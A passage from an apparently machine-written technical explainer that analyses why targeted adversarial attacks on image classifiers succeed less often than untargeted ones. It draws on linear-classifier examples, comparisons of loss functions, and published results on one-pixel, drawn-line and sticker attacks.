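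The restriction alone creates this gap, which grows with the number of classes. The effect would be smaller in a real classifier, because the weight differences all contain the source class's weights, so the classes' projections tend to rise and fall together. On the other hand, the table includes only the distance to the boundary with the source class, not competition from other wrong classes.

### One target, K − 1 inequalities

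With K classes, a targeted attack must satisfy K − 1 inequalities at once (nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet), while an untargeted attack has to satisfy only one.

In a linear classifier, each of the K − 1 differences between the target's logit and another logit depends linearly on the m numbers the attacker controls. If m is at least K − 1 and these differences are linearly independent inside the subspace, an attacker with an unlimited budget can give them any values, and so can make any class win. The independence condition is necessary, and class D in the previous section breaks it because its logit depended on A's and B's.

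When a perturbation has fewer than K − 1 adjustable numbers, where K is the number of classes, there is no guarantee that any setting of them makes a given target the top class. The target's logit must exceed every other class's logit, which gives K − 1 inequalities. Changing a single pixel at a fixed position on CIFAR-10 provides three numbers to satisfy nine inequalities, and drawing ten lines on an ImageNet image provides 40 numbers to satisfy 999. The attack can still succeed, because an inequality is much easier to satisfy than an equation. Even one number can satisfy all 999 inequalities if changing it happens to raise the target's logit faster than any other.

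*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) shows that one perturbation can satisfy more inequalities than it has adjustable numbers. Fort looked for a single perturbation that, when added to many different images, makes the model assign each image a class chosen at random for it from ImageNet. With 224 by 224 pixels, this succeeded for all the images in sets of about 160. That amounts to 159,840 inequalities, slightly more than the 150,528 numbers he could adjust. The changes had no fixed size limit, and the largest were well above 8/255.

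Fort also ran the attack at lower resolutions, then enlarged the altered images to 224 by 224 pixels for the same network. A coarser perturbation has fewer values to adjust, and it sent fewer images to their targets. Judging from his plots, he found that the number of images that reached their targets grew in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution. This targeted test varies the degrees of freedom while keeping the network the same, but it measures how many targets one perturbation can reach rather than how often a single target is reachable.

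### An attacker with one direction

To illustrate the inequalities with m = 1, suppose the attacker in the earlier example with classes A, B and C can move the image in only one direction, by an amount s of zero or more. Each unit of movement raises A's logit by 2, B's by 3 and C's by 2.5, and leaves the source's unchanged. The logits are then 10 for the source, 8 + 2s for A, 4 + 3s for B and 1 + 2.5s for C.

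| s | Source | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | source |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3.5 | source and A tie |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 11 | A and B tie |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 22 | 16 | B |
| 14 | 10 | 36 | 46 | 36 | B |

Class A has the highest score from s = 1 until B overtakes it at s = 4. B matches the source's score at s = 2, but A is then two points above both. C passes the source at s = 3.6 and A at s = 14, but it doesn't have the highest score at any budget because B starts above C and rises faster.

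A rival class can therefore block the target. The distance formula compares each class only with the source and gives 1 for A and 2 for B. Both distances are twice those in the full space, so by this formula the restriction leaves the ratio at 2. However, the attacker needs perturbations of size 1 for A and 4 for B. In the full space the attacker could move towards B without raising A's logit, but under the restriction every step that raises B's logit also raises A's.

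Some targets are also unreachable only because of the restriction. With every direction available, C is 1.5 away. With only this one, the attacker can't reach C at any budget, even though they can raise its logit as high as they like. A second direction may help. Suppose the attacker gains a direction at right angles to the first that raises C's logit by 1 per unit and leaves the other logits alone. They can then reach C with a change of about 6.3, combining 2.8 in the first direction with 5.6 in the second. This is still more than four times the distance in the full space.

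Along any straight line in input space, a linear classifier's logits change linearly with the size of the perturbation, so each class has the highest logit on at most one interval. As the perturbation grows, the predicted classes appear in order of increasing slope. Once it is large enough, the prediction stays at the class with the greatest slope, and any class that hasn't been predicted by then can't be reached by going further along that line.

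The class a real network predicts can also change several times along a line. Fort took a picture that a ResNet50 classified as a container ship and found a single perturbation that, at ten increasing strengths, changed the prediction to ten different classes he had chosen in advance. He made another perturbation for a picture of a bird, which the network classified as a nematode at every strength from 1 to about 160, although he had optimised the perturbation only up to 60. An attacker who could control only the strength of these perturbations could therefore reach ten chosen classes with the first and one with the second. But Fort optimised both over every pixel to produce those classes, so his results don't show that a line in an arbitrary direction would pass through many classes.

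### Searching random subspaces for a chosen class

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, ran targeted searches in random subspaces. They chose a random subspace through a training image of a class other than the target and searched it, with no limit on the size of the change, for an image that the network assigned to the target class with high probability. They repeated the search with new subspaces and starting images to estimate how many dimensions were needed to reach a probability of 50%, which is enough to make the target the output.

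In small random subspaces, the search usually failed to reach the target class. As the number of dimensions grew, the probability it achieved for that class rose gradually towards 1. For a well-trained network on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 dimensions were enough for each of the ten classes, though the number varied by class. So an attacker can generally reach any chosen class within a random subspace of about 2% of the dimensions, if the size of the perturbation is not limited.

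The researchers explain this by counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane almost always meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two random lines almost always miss. A decision region has volume, so it has all 3,072 dimensions, but it may be wide in some directions and thin in others. Its effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which it is wide, as seen from the starting image. A random subspace usually meets the region if its dimension and the region's effective dimension add up to at least 3,072. The effective dimensions they found were all above 3,000.

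Fort and colleagues also found that subspaces built from patterns that each altered a single pixel value needed somewhat more dimensions than subspaces built from patterns spread over the whole image. Spreading each pattern over even a few values removed the difference. Averaging the outputs of several networks raised the number of dimensions needed, at first roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Training a network on randomly shuffled labels also raised the number of dimensions needed.

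The experiment doesn't measure the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks because it didn't include an untargeted search, which can't need more dimensions than a search for the easiest class. The figure of 72 is an upper estimate because the target can be the output with a probability below 50%, and the search may have missed some points. The √(d/m) rule suggests that many of the changes would not fit within an ordinary budget.

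An attack that can change every pixel seems able to reach any target class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked every pair of source and target classes in their three datasets and found none that was unattainable in practice.

### Ink, clipped pixels and moving lines

If perturbations are restricted to a subspace, an attacker who can add a pattern can also subtract it. A black pen, however, can darken paper but not lighten it. In a linear classifier, darkening a pixel raises the target's score relative to the source's only if the target's weight on that pixel is lower. If such pixels account for about half of the total squared weight difference, an attacker who can darken any pixel but lighten none needs an L₂ change about √2 times as large as one who can do both. That factor is small and similar for most classes.

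The effect is harsher when only a few strokes are available. If one stroke in a fixed place has an even chance of favouring each wrong class over the source, it will favour a given target half of the time. When it doesn't, drawing it more heavily favours the source even more. An untargeted attack with nine independent wrong classes would find at least one favoured class 99.8% of the time. In reality the classes aren't independent, because a stroke that covers the feature the network uses to recognise the source helps all the wrong classes at once.

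Pixel values also have a minimum and a maximum. A black pixel can't get darker, and a pixel at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1. Godfrey and colleagues had to clip every altered image back into the permitted range. In the example with one direction, suppose the pixels that raise B's logit all reach their limit at s = 3. B's logit then stops at 13, when A's is already 14, and B never becomes the predicted class. Clipping has made a distant target unreachable without affecting the untargeted attack, which had succeeded by s = 1.

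Moving a line fits the subspace model least well. If a subspace contains a picture with a line on the left and the same picture with the line on the right, it also contains the picture halfway between them, which has two grey lines. The pen can't draw that, but it can draw one black line in the middle, which isn't on the straight path between the two pictures. Moving a line further also doesn't necessarily make the change larger. If a line one pixel wide and 100 pixels long moves sideways by one pixel on white paper, 100 pixels turn white and 100 turn black, an L₂ change of about 14. If it moves by 50 pixels, the change is the same. Where two lines cross, the second adds no ink, so their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects.

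The line-drawing attack has 40 degrees of freedom, but its lines can be placed to darken any pixel in the image, so it is not confined to a 40-dimensional subspace. From any given drawing, small movements of the ends of the lines can change the image in about 40 directions, and those directions change as the lines move. Similarly, the one-pixel attack can use any of 1,024 three-dimensional subspaces on a CIFAR-10 image, one for each pixel position. A target class that can't be reached by changing one pixel may therefore be reachable by changing another.

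### Where the linear account stops being reliable

This freedom to choose is one reason the √(d/m) rule is a poor guide to such attacks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L₂ change of 0.17 to reach the easiest class when they could change every pixel. If only the three colour values of one random pixel can change, the rule multiplies this by 32, giving 5.4. Even turning a pixel from black to white is a change of only 1.7, so by this rule a one-pixel attack should almost never work. Yet Su and colleagues changed the class of between 23% and 35% of CIFAR-10 images by choosing the pixel as well as its colour. They attacked different networks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

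Curvature is another reason. A tighter restriction forces the image to travel further, and the gradients at the starting point predict the logits less accurately as the distance grows. Fawzi and colleagues extended their theorem to classifiers with curved boundaries, provided the curves are gentle. They measure this by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. Its radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number the attacker can use. The radius must therefore be at least 500 times the distance if the attacker can use 1% of the dimensions, and more than 3,000 times if the attacker can use five out of 3,072.

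In two-dimensional slices through three classifiers, the boundaries were almost flat except where several classes met. The curvature in one classifier's slice satisfied the condition even when m was a thousandth of d. But a slice can miss curvature in other directions, and the researchers didn't estimate the full quantity because it is hard to approximate in so many dimensions.

The condition is also harder to meet for distant classes, since the required radius grows with the distance. To cover classifiers with many classes, Fawzi and colleagues left out classes that are far from the image or share no boundary with the source class. This doesn't affect a result about untargeted attacks, which would never go to those classes, but a targeted attack may have one of them as its target. The theorem also doesn't cover boundaries between two wrong classes, which a targeted attack may have to cross.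 In the example with one direction, the image crosses such a boundary when it moves from A's region into B's.

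## Why the search for a chosen class is harder

A targeted attack can fail because no allowed change puts the image in the target's region, as with class C when the attacker had only one direction, or because the search misses a change that would. The two failures look the same, but running a better search can sometimes show which one occurred. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet tests, the fast gradient sign method missed nearly all random targets in a single step but reached nearly all of them in many small steps. Neither version had a perturbation budget, so an allowed change existed for most of the targets that the single step missed.

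### The gradients of the two goals

Most white-box attacks are variants of projected gradient descent. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of a **loss**, a number that measures progress towards the goal, and moves the image a short way along that gradient. If the image has left the allowed set, the attack moves it back to the nearest point inside. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, write this as one procedure for both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the source class, while a targeted attack decreases the loss for the target class, so the step has the opposite sign.

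The usual loss for a class k is its **cross-entropy**, −log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that softmax gives the class. In terms of the logits,

−log pₖ = −Zₖ + log Σᵢ e^(Zᵢ).

Suppose the network is linear around the current image, so each logit Zᵢ has a fixed gradient wᵢ. The first term then has the gradient −wₖ. The gradient of the logarithm is the average of all the wᵢ, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the two parts combine into Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − wₖ). The attacks therefore move the image in these directions:

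- untargeted: the sum of pᵢ(wᵢ − wₛ) over every class i other than the source s;
- targeted: the sum of pᵢ(wₜ − wᵢ) over every class i other than the target t.

The untargeted direction is a weighted mixture of the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the likeliest wrong class has the largest weight. In the earlier example with logits of cat 9, dog 7, fox 4 and truck 1, the probabilities are 87.5%, 11.8%, 0.6% and 0.03%. Dog has 95% of the total weight, so the image moves almost straight towards dog, and if a step raises dog's probability, its weight grows. A less likely class can still dominate if its logit responds much more strongly to changes in the pixels. When two wrong classes are about equally likely, the image moves between them. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) consider this a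 weakness of the untargeted loss, because it is hard to concentrate the search on one direction.

The targeted direction always raises the target's logit, but the classes it works against change during the attack. If the target is truck, cat has 88% of the weight at first, so the attack mainly raises truck relative to cat. In the earlier example, this led to logits of cat 6, dog 8, fox 5 and truck 3. An untargeted attack would already have finished by then, because dog has overtaken cat, but the targeted attack must now mainly raise truck relative to dog, which has 84% of the weight while cat has 11%.

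A single-step attack computes its gradient only once, while the source class still has the highest score, so it can't adjust its direction when another class overtakes the source. This may be one reason, besides curvature, why the fast gradient sign method reached so few targets.

### Saturation

The weights in the untargeted direction add up to 1 − pₛ, which is close to zero when the network is confident in the source class. This is called **saturation**. Attacks with an L∞ budget usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient doesn't weaken them unless the computer rounds it to zero. If all the logits in the example were a hundred times larger, the predicted class would be the same, but dog's probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero.

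In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network on which this happened. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% under an untargeted cross-entropy attack. When they divided its logits by a constant, nearly the same attack became far more effective. They also designed a loss that rescaling doesn't affect, the **difference of logits ratio**. It subtracts the source class's logit from the highest wrong class's logit, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With this loss, an untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 44.50%, and targeted runs reduced it to 41.16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the loss rather than from choosing targets.

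For a targeted attack, the weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability. This sum is close to 1 at the start and approaches zero only once the network is confident in the target, when a white-box attack has already succeeded. Saturation therefore doesn't explain why targeted white-box attacks fail more often, and at the start it affects untargeted attacks more. It matters in transfer attacks, which benefit from raising the target's logit further after the first success. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that under cross-entropy the gap between the target's logit and the others soon stops growing.

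### Four losses on the same logits

Attackers can also use losses that don't saturate. The **margin loss** for a targeted attack is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and the **logit loss** is the target's logit alone. Some methods use the target's logit minus the source's. The attack increases all three as written here, though papers often write them with the opposite sign. The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers each logit when truck is the target. The first two columns use the logits before and after the earlier attack, and the third uses invented logits for an attack that has succeeded.

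| Loss | cat 9, dog 7, fox 4, truck 1 | cat 6, dog 8, fox 5, truck 3 | cat 5, dog 6, fox 4, truck 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | truck +1.00, cat −0.88, dog −0.12, fox −0.01 | truck +0.99, dog −0.84, cat −0.11, fox −0.04 | all below 0.0001 |
| Margin | truck +1, cat −1 | truck +1, dog −1 | truck +1, dog −1 |
| Target minus source | truck +1, cat −1 | truck +1, cat −1 | truck +1, cat −1 |
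| Logit | truck +1 | truck +1 | truck +1 |

When dog becomes the highest-scoring class, cross-entropy and the margin loss both shift toward lowering dog's score, cross-entropy gradually and the margin loss abruptly. The target-minus-source loss continues to lower cat's score, even though cat no longer has the highest score. The logit loss depends only on the target's logit.

The choice of loss can decide whether an attack succeeds. In the earlier example where moving towards B also raised A's logit, a budget of 1.2 is enough to reach B by the best route but not by moving straight along B's weights. The logit loss takes the straight route, which raises B's logit to 11.2 and A's to 11.6, so the classifier outputs A. The target-minus-source loss gives the same result because the source's weights are zero here. The margin loss penalises A's logit once A leads, so it can reach B.

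*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared three losses in untargeted attacks and found the margin loss the most reliable on average, although cross-entropy did better on some networks. Combining the two in one run lowered accuracy by about one more percentage point on average.

### One peak or several

For a linear classifier, the margin loss of a targeted attack is the smallest of K − 1 linear functions, one for each class the target must beat. This loss has no separate peaks over a **convex** set, which is a set that contains the straight path between any two of its points. L₂ and L∞ budgets both define convex sets, so an uphill search with suitable step sizes reaches the best point from any start and finds the target class if it is reachable.

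For a linear classifier and a convex allowed set, an untargeted search can get stuck, whereas a targeted search with the margin loss fails only if its target is out of reach. Any wrong class will do for an untargeted attack, so its margin loss is the largest of K − 1 linear functions, which can have several peaks of different heights. The search may therefore climb towards a class that can't quite overtake the source class within the budget, even though another class in the opposite direction could.

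Targeted cross-entropy doesn't get stuck on separate peaks in this setting either, but the model may still output another class at the point where the target's probability is highest. Suppose the attacker can move an image only along a straight path between two points. At one end, the target has a probability of 45% and two other classes have 46% and 9%. At the other end, the target has 36% and the others have 32% each. The model outputs the target along most of the path, but cross-entropy leads to the first end, where the target's probability is highest but another class is slightly ahead.

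These guarantees require both a linear classifier and a convex set of allowed images. A neural network's logits are nonlinear in the input, so a targeted search can get stuck as well. If the changes must be lines drawn with a pen, the guarantees don't hold even for a linear classifier, because the pen can't produce the images that lie between two drawings, so the allowed set isn't convex.

### Gradients through the position of a shape

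An attacker who draws a line or places a sticker has to adjust its position rather than individual pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for a position parameter θ is

∂L/∂θ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂θ),

where L is the loss and the sum covers every pixel value xⱼ. The first factor is the ordinary pixel gradient, and the second measures how much each pixel changes as the shape moves.

When a line has sharp edges, moving its end by a tiny fraction of a pixel changes nothing until a pixel suddenly flips from white to black, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Khachaturov and colleagues therefore render their lines with soft edges, so that pixel values change smoothly as the lines move and they can compute a gradient for each of a line's four coordinates. They use the same loss for targeted and untargeted attacks, but reverse its sign for untargeted ones.

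Even with soft edges, moving a line slightly changes only the pixels near its edges. Moving a vertical bar to the right covers pixels on its right edge and uncovers pixels on its left, so the gradient compares the effects of ink along those two edges. It does not show how well the bar would work 50 pixels away, and it is almost zero if neither edge is near a sensitive part of the image. The gradient can also be misleading because it measures the effect of darkening a pixel very slightly, whereas the pen turns the pixel black. Colours are easier to adjust because a sticker's colour values are pixel values, with the same gradients as in an ordinary attack.

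A small example shows how position creates local optima, even in a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker can ink one of ten columns, and that this raises the target's logit relative to the source's by the following amounts:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

If the source leads the target by 5, only column 8 works. A search that always moves to the better neighbouring column reaches column 8 if it starts anywhere in columns 5 to 10. If it starts in columns 1 to 4, it stops at column 2, where the gain is only 2. A search from one random start therefore succeeds 60% of the time.

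More lines can make this much worse for a distant target. Suppose the attacker has ten such strips, with a line in each. If reaching the target requires the best column in all ten, a single random start succeeds only 0.6% of the time. An untargeted attack that needs the best column in just one strip succeeds from a single random start 99.99% of the time. In practice, lines interact and targets rarely require every line to be in its best column, but a target that starts further behind usually needs more lines in good positions.

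Khachaturov and colleagues suggest two reasons why their targeted attacks work poorly. The first is that the extra constraints make the optimisation harder, while black straight lines give the search too little flexibility. The target may therefore be unreachable or just hard to find. The second is that the lines must be very precise, because small changes to the image alter the output. The search can easily miss a target that only a narrow range of positions can reach. The researchers also expect that coloured lines, variable thickness or other shapes would improve control over the output, but they didn't test this.

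### Evidence from rotated and shifted images

Rotations and shifts together have only three parameters, few enough to search almost exhaustively. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. It compared a 200-step gradient search from random starting values with a grid search over 775 combinations. The grid search was much stronger, reducing a standard network's accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

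When researchers plotted the loss against the rotation and shift parameters, they found many separate peaks. Attacks on individual pixels also have many peaks, but in earlier experiments these had similar heights, so stopping at any of them gives a good result. The peaks for rotations and shifts vary more in height, so the result depends on where the search starts.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most misclassifications. Checking 7,500 combinations reduced accuracy only slightly more than checking a coarser grid, so the coarser grid had missed few errors. The gradient search therefore often failed in these tests when a successful change was available.

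Gradient search can perform poorly even with a single parameter. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) rotated photographs of runways to disrupt a system that estimates an aircraft's position. Gradient search often did worse than trying random rotations. This wasn't a classification task, and Engstrom and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, so neither experiment measures how much harder targeted attacks are. But a targeted attack on a classifier would involve searching the same kind of loss surface with fewer acceptable outcomes.

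An exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as shapes are added. With 20 possible values per coordinate, one line has 160,000 settings, and ten lines have about 10^52. So when a targeted attack using drawn lines fails, it is usually unclear whether the target was unreachable or the search missed it.

### What restarts can and can't do

A **restart** runs the search again from a new random position and keeps the best result. In the example with ten columns, two starts succeed 84% of the time and five starts 99%. Restarts help only if some starting positions lead to the target, so they don't help when the target class is unreachable.

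A targeted attack may also need many more random starts. Suppose that a random start leads to each of nine wrong classes 1% of the time and otherwise fails. With 20 starts, an untargeted attack succeeds 85% of the time and a targeted attack 18%. The targeted attack would need 188 starts to match the untargeted rate. In practice the difference should be smaller, because a targeted loss steers more starts towards the chosen class.

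Khachaturov and colleagues found that the initial positions of the lines had to be handled carefully, so they combined gradient steps with repeated random proposals. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) recommend tuning the loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts.

### Targeted attacks as tests of robustness

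Researchers who test a classifier's robustness often look for any misclassification by running a separate targeted attack for each wrong class. This finds more misclassifications than attacking with an untargeted loss, which may seem to contradict the claim that targeted attacks are harder.

Gowal and colleagues call their version MultiTargeted. Each restart picks a different wrong class and maximises its logit minus the source's. The attack counts any misclassification as a success, even if the image ends up in a different class from the one picked. The researchers illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. Increasing the input raises one wrong class, but not enough to overtake the source within the budget, while decreasing it allows the other wrong class to overtake the source. With the untargeted margin loss, half of all random starts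 move the input in the wrong direction, so two starts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted always succeeds in two starts because it tries each wrong class once.

Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers of this kind. Where a misclassification was possible, the ordinary attack found one 96.16% of the time with two starts, or 92.39% when only one wrong class could overtake the source class. MultiTargeted found one every time. They prove that it always will for any locally linear classifier and convex set of allowed perturbations, given at least one run per wrong class.

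The table compares the two approaches on networks trained to resist attacks. It shows accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The Croce and Hein rows use the difference of logits ratio and its targeted version.

| Experiment | Images | Untargeted loss | One loss per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, first network | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| | CIFAR-10, second network | 53.70% | 53.07% |
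| | MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| | ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| | MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Croce and Hein found that the targeted runs were stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons outside MNIST, by up to 12.48 percentage points. But they gave the untargeted attack five restarts and ran the targeted one on nine target classes, so the extra runs may explain part of the difference. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of steps, and the targeted attack's advantage was under one point. On MNIST, the untargeted loss was usually stronger. Gowal and colleagues attribute their own MNIST result to a network that is far from linear near the test images, which makes restarts more important than the choice of loss.

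Evaluators still rely on targeted attacks. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark, are targeted. One of them, the fast adaptive boundary attack, is targeted partly to save computing time, since the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) added two untargeted attacks to AutoAttack, which raised its success by only 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation.

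Xie and colleagues instead recommend an untargeted attack that compares the probabilities of the source class and the most likely wrong class, followed by targeted runs on nine classes. On 29 networks, this combination lowered accuracy by up to 0.15 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, in about a quarter of the time. The targeted runs generally helped more than the other attacks they tried adding to the untargeted one.

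Targeted runs can be better at finding misclassifications even though targeted attacks succeed less often, because evaluators pool the results. In Gowal and colleagues' three-class example, MultiTargeted has an untargeted success rate of 100%, but an attacker with a randomly assigned target would succeed only half the time because one of the two wrong classes is unreachable. A run that misses its target can also count as an untargeted success, as in the earlier example with a budget of 1.2, where the run aimed at B ended in A.

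The advantage is less certain when the attacker can only draw or place shapes. Gowal and colleagues constructed two examples with a linear classifier and a nonconvex allowed set. In one, MultiTargeted found the best attack from fewer starting positions than the ordinary margin loss did. In the other, where the input was shifted slightly, MultiTargeted found the best attack from more starting positions than the margin loss.

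## Measured success with drawn lines, single pixels, stickers and patches

Khachaturov and colleagues tested their line-drawing attack on a small classifier, YOLOv8n-cls, using 500 ImageNet photographs. Drawing 12 black lines changed the predicted class of 87.8% of the photographs, but the attack was poor at producing a class chosen in advance. Other researchers, however, have produced chosen classes by putting a few stickers on a road sign. These attacks differ in how much of the image they cover, how many numbers the attacker controls and how far each pixel may change.

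### Black lines on photographs

Besides moving its soft-edged lines along the gradient, the attack repeatedly generates new lines and prunes those that contribute least.

People who copy the lines with a marker pen will misplace them slightly. A second version of the loss therefore favours lines that still work after small shifts. In a user study, participants drew the lines over printed photographs, using the digital version as a guide.

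The table compares the measured untargeted success rates with a simple model in which each line is a separate attempt with a 15.2% chance of success, the rate for a single line.

| Lines | Coordinates | Untargeted rate | Separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 36 | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| 12 | 48 | 87.8% | 86.2% |

Extra lines help an untargeted attack roughly as much as extra attempts would. Some photographs are easier to attack than others, which would lower the figures in the last column, so the lines must help one another to some extent. Repetition alone helps a targeted attack far less. If a line that changed the class were equally likely to produce any of the 999 wrong classes, 12 separate attempts would reach a particular class in about 0.2% of photographs. To do better, the attack has to steer the output towards the target by adjusting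 only 48 coordinates. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 3,000 times as many values.

Khachaturov and colleagues plot their targeted success rates without giving exact figures. They offer two explanations for the poor results, that lines are inflexible and that they need precise placement. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two because all the targeted attacks used straight black lines.

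Researchers could test the first explanation by giving the lines colour or curvature. They could test the second by shifting successful drawings slightly and comparing how often the targeted and untargeted ones stop working. Other studies contain partial versions of both tests.

### Curves and colours

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) used black Bézier curves, which are smooth curves, each defined by four control points (eight numbers). They ran only untargeted attacks and chose Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, partly because an untargeted attack could succeed too easily on a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet. The line-drawing attack's untargeted success rates may likewise be much higher because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

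Their search first changes the class and only then shrinks the drawing, because attempts to do both at once often failed. It accepts a drawing only if it still works under ten small random displacements. Volunteers then copied the curves on a tablet. In one example, three small circles made a classifier misclassify a helicopter as an aeroplane, and circles drawn by hand on other pictures of helicopters had the same effect. So at least some untargeted attacks do not need precise placement.

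Curvature by itself seems to add little. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) compares Bézier curves of order 1, which are straight lines, with curves of orders 2 to 4, allowing each 133 pixels. Performance was similar for all four orders.

Colour may matter more. In *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) let the attacker choose one colour for each shape, so seven numbers define a straight line and ten define a curve. They used **differential evolution**, a search that keeps a population of candidate drawings, recombines them at random and retains those that score better. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. The table gives their targeted success rates on CIFAR-10, with the average share of pixels covered in brackets.

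| Shape | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 61.1% (2.6%) | 75.4% (5.0%) | 83.3% (6.8%) |
| Curves | 66.3% (4.1%) | 86.5% (6.0%) | 92.1% (7.5%) |

Seven numbers were enough to reach the chosen class on most images. The curves did better than the lines, but this may be because they covered more pixels.

On ImageNet, the targeted attacks failed to converge after several hundred iterations, and Jere and colleagues switched to untargeted attacks with the same kinds of shape. These changed the predicted class of 70% of images with two curves, 73% with three curves and 42% with three straight lines. For two straight lines, they report 33% in their table but 30% and 60% in different places in the text. The shapes were thinner relative to the image than on CIFAR-10 and covered at most 1.3% of it.

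The scoring rule may have contributed to the failure. The targeted search maximised the logarithm of the target's probability minus 50 times the logarithm of the source's. Halving the source's probability therefore counted as much as multiplying the target's by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. That might work with ten classes, where an image that leaves the source class can only enter one of nine others. With 1,000 classes, a search that mostly lowers the source's probability will usually end in one of the 998 classes that are neither source nor target. Jere and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, but weights that work for CIFAR-10 may not suit ImageNet.

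### Lines with a separate value for every pixel

Jere and colleagues also tested a much less constrained kind of line. They chose targets at random, fixed each line at a random position, and used a search to set every pixel on it separately, allowing values outside the range that an image can contain. No pen or printer could produce such a line, but the experiment shows what an attacker can do with full control over the pixels in a small area.

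| Images | | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | targeted rate | 54.9% | 76.8% | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| | share of pixels | 3.3% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet | targeted rate | 44.0% | 80.5% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| | share of pixels | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

With four curves instead of lines, the success rate on ImageNet was 98.8%. The attacker could set less than 2% of the pixels, in randomly picked places, and still reached a random target on nearly every image.

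With two or more lines, the attack succeeded more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and the lines covered a smaller share of each image. This may be because the ImageNet lines contained more free values. If the ImageNet images were 224 pixels square, four lines contained about 2,800 values, compared with about 135 on CIFAR-10. But the ImageNet search could also query the network ten times as often, so the difference can't be attributed to the number of values alone. Even with a single line on ImageNet, which gave it about 840 values to satisfy 999 inequalities, the attack reached its target 44% of the time.

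Each pixel in these lines could take its own value, including values outside the normal range. Jere and colleagues tested the effect of out-of-range values alone by allowing them on movable lines of a single colour. On CIFAR-10, one, two and three such lines had targeted success rates of 63.5%, 68.5% and 72.2%, compared with 61.1%, 75.4% and 83.3% for ordinary colours. The wider range still includes every ordinary colour, so the lower rates for two and three lines must come from the search or from chance. On ImageNet most of these attacks ran out of queries, so extreme values alone did not make targets easy to find.

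The opposite test is less informative. In an early trial, lines in fixed positions with valid colours succeeded only about 2% of the time. Jere and colleagues don't say whether each pixel had its own colour in that trial, so the result can't show how often a line would succeed if each pixel could take any valid colour.

### One, three and five pixels

Su and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of targeted and untargeted success rates under a tight restriction. They counted an untargeted success whenever any of their nine targeted attacks on an image worked, so both rates come from the same searches.

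The last column of the table, calculated from these rates, gives the average number of wrong classes the attack reached on images where it reached at least one. A value of 1 would mean that each vulnerable image led to only one wrong class, and a value of 9 would mean that there was no gap between the targeted and untargeted success rates.

| Images | Pixels | Network | Targeted | Untargeted | Classes per vulnerable image |
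|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 1 | All-convolutional | 3.6% | 22.7% | 1.4 |
| | 1 | Network in Network | 4.9% | 32.0% | 1.4 |
| | 1 | VGG16 | 6.0% | 30.3% | 1.8 |
| Kaggle version | 1 | All-convolutional | 19.8% | 68.7% | 2.6 |
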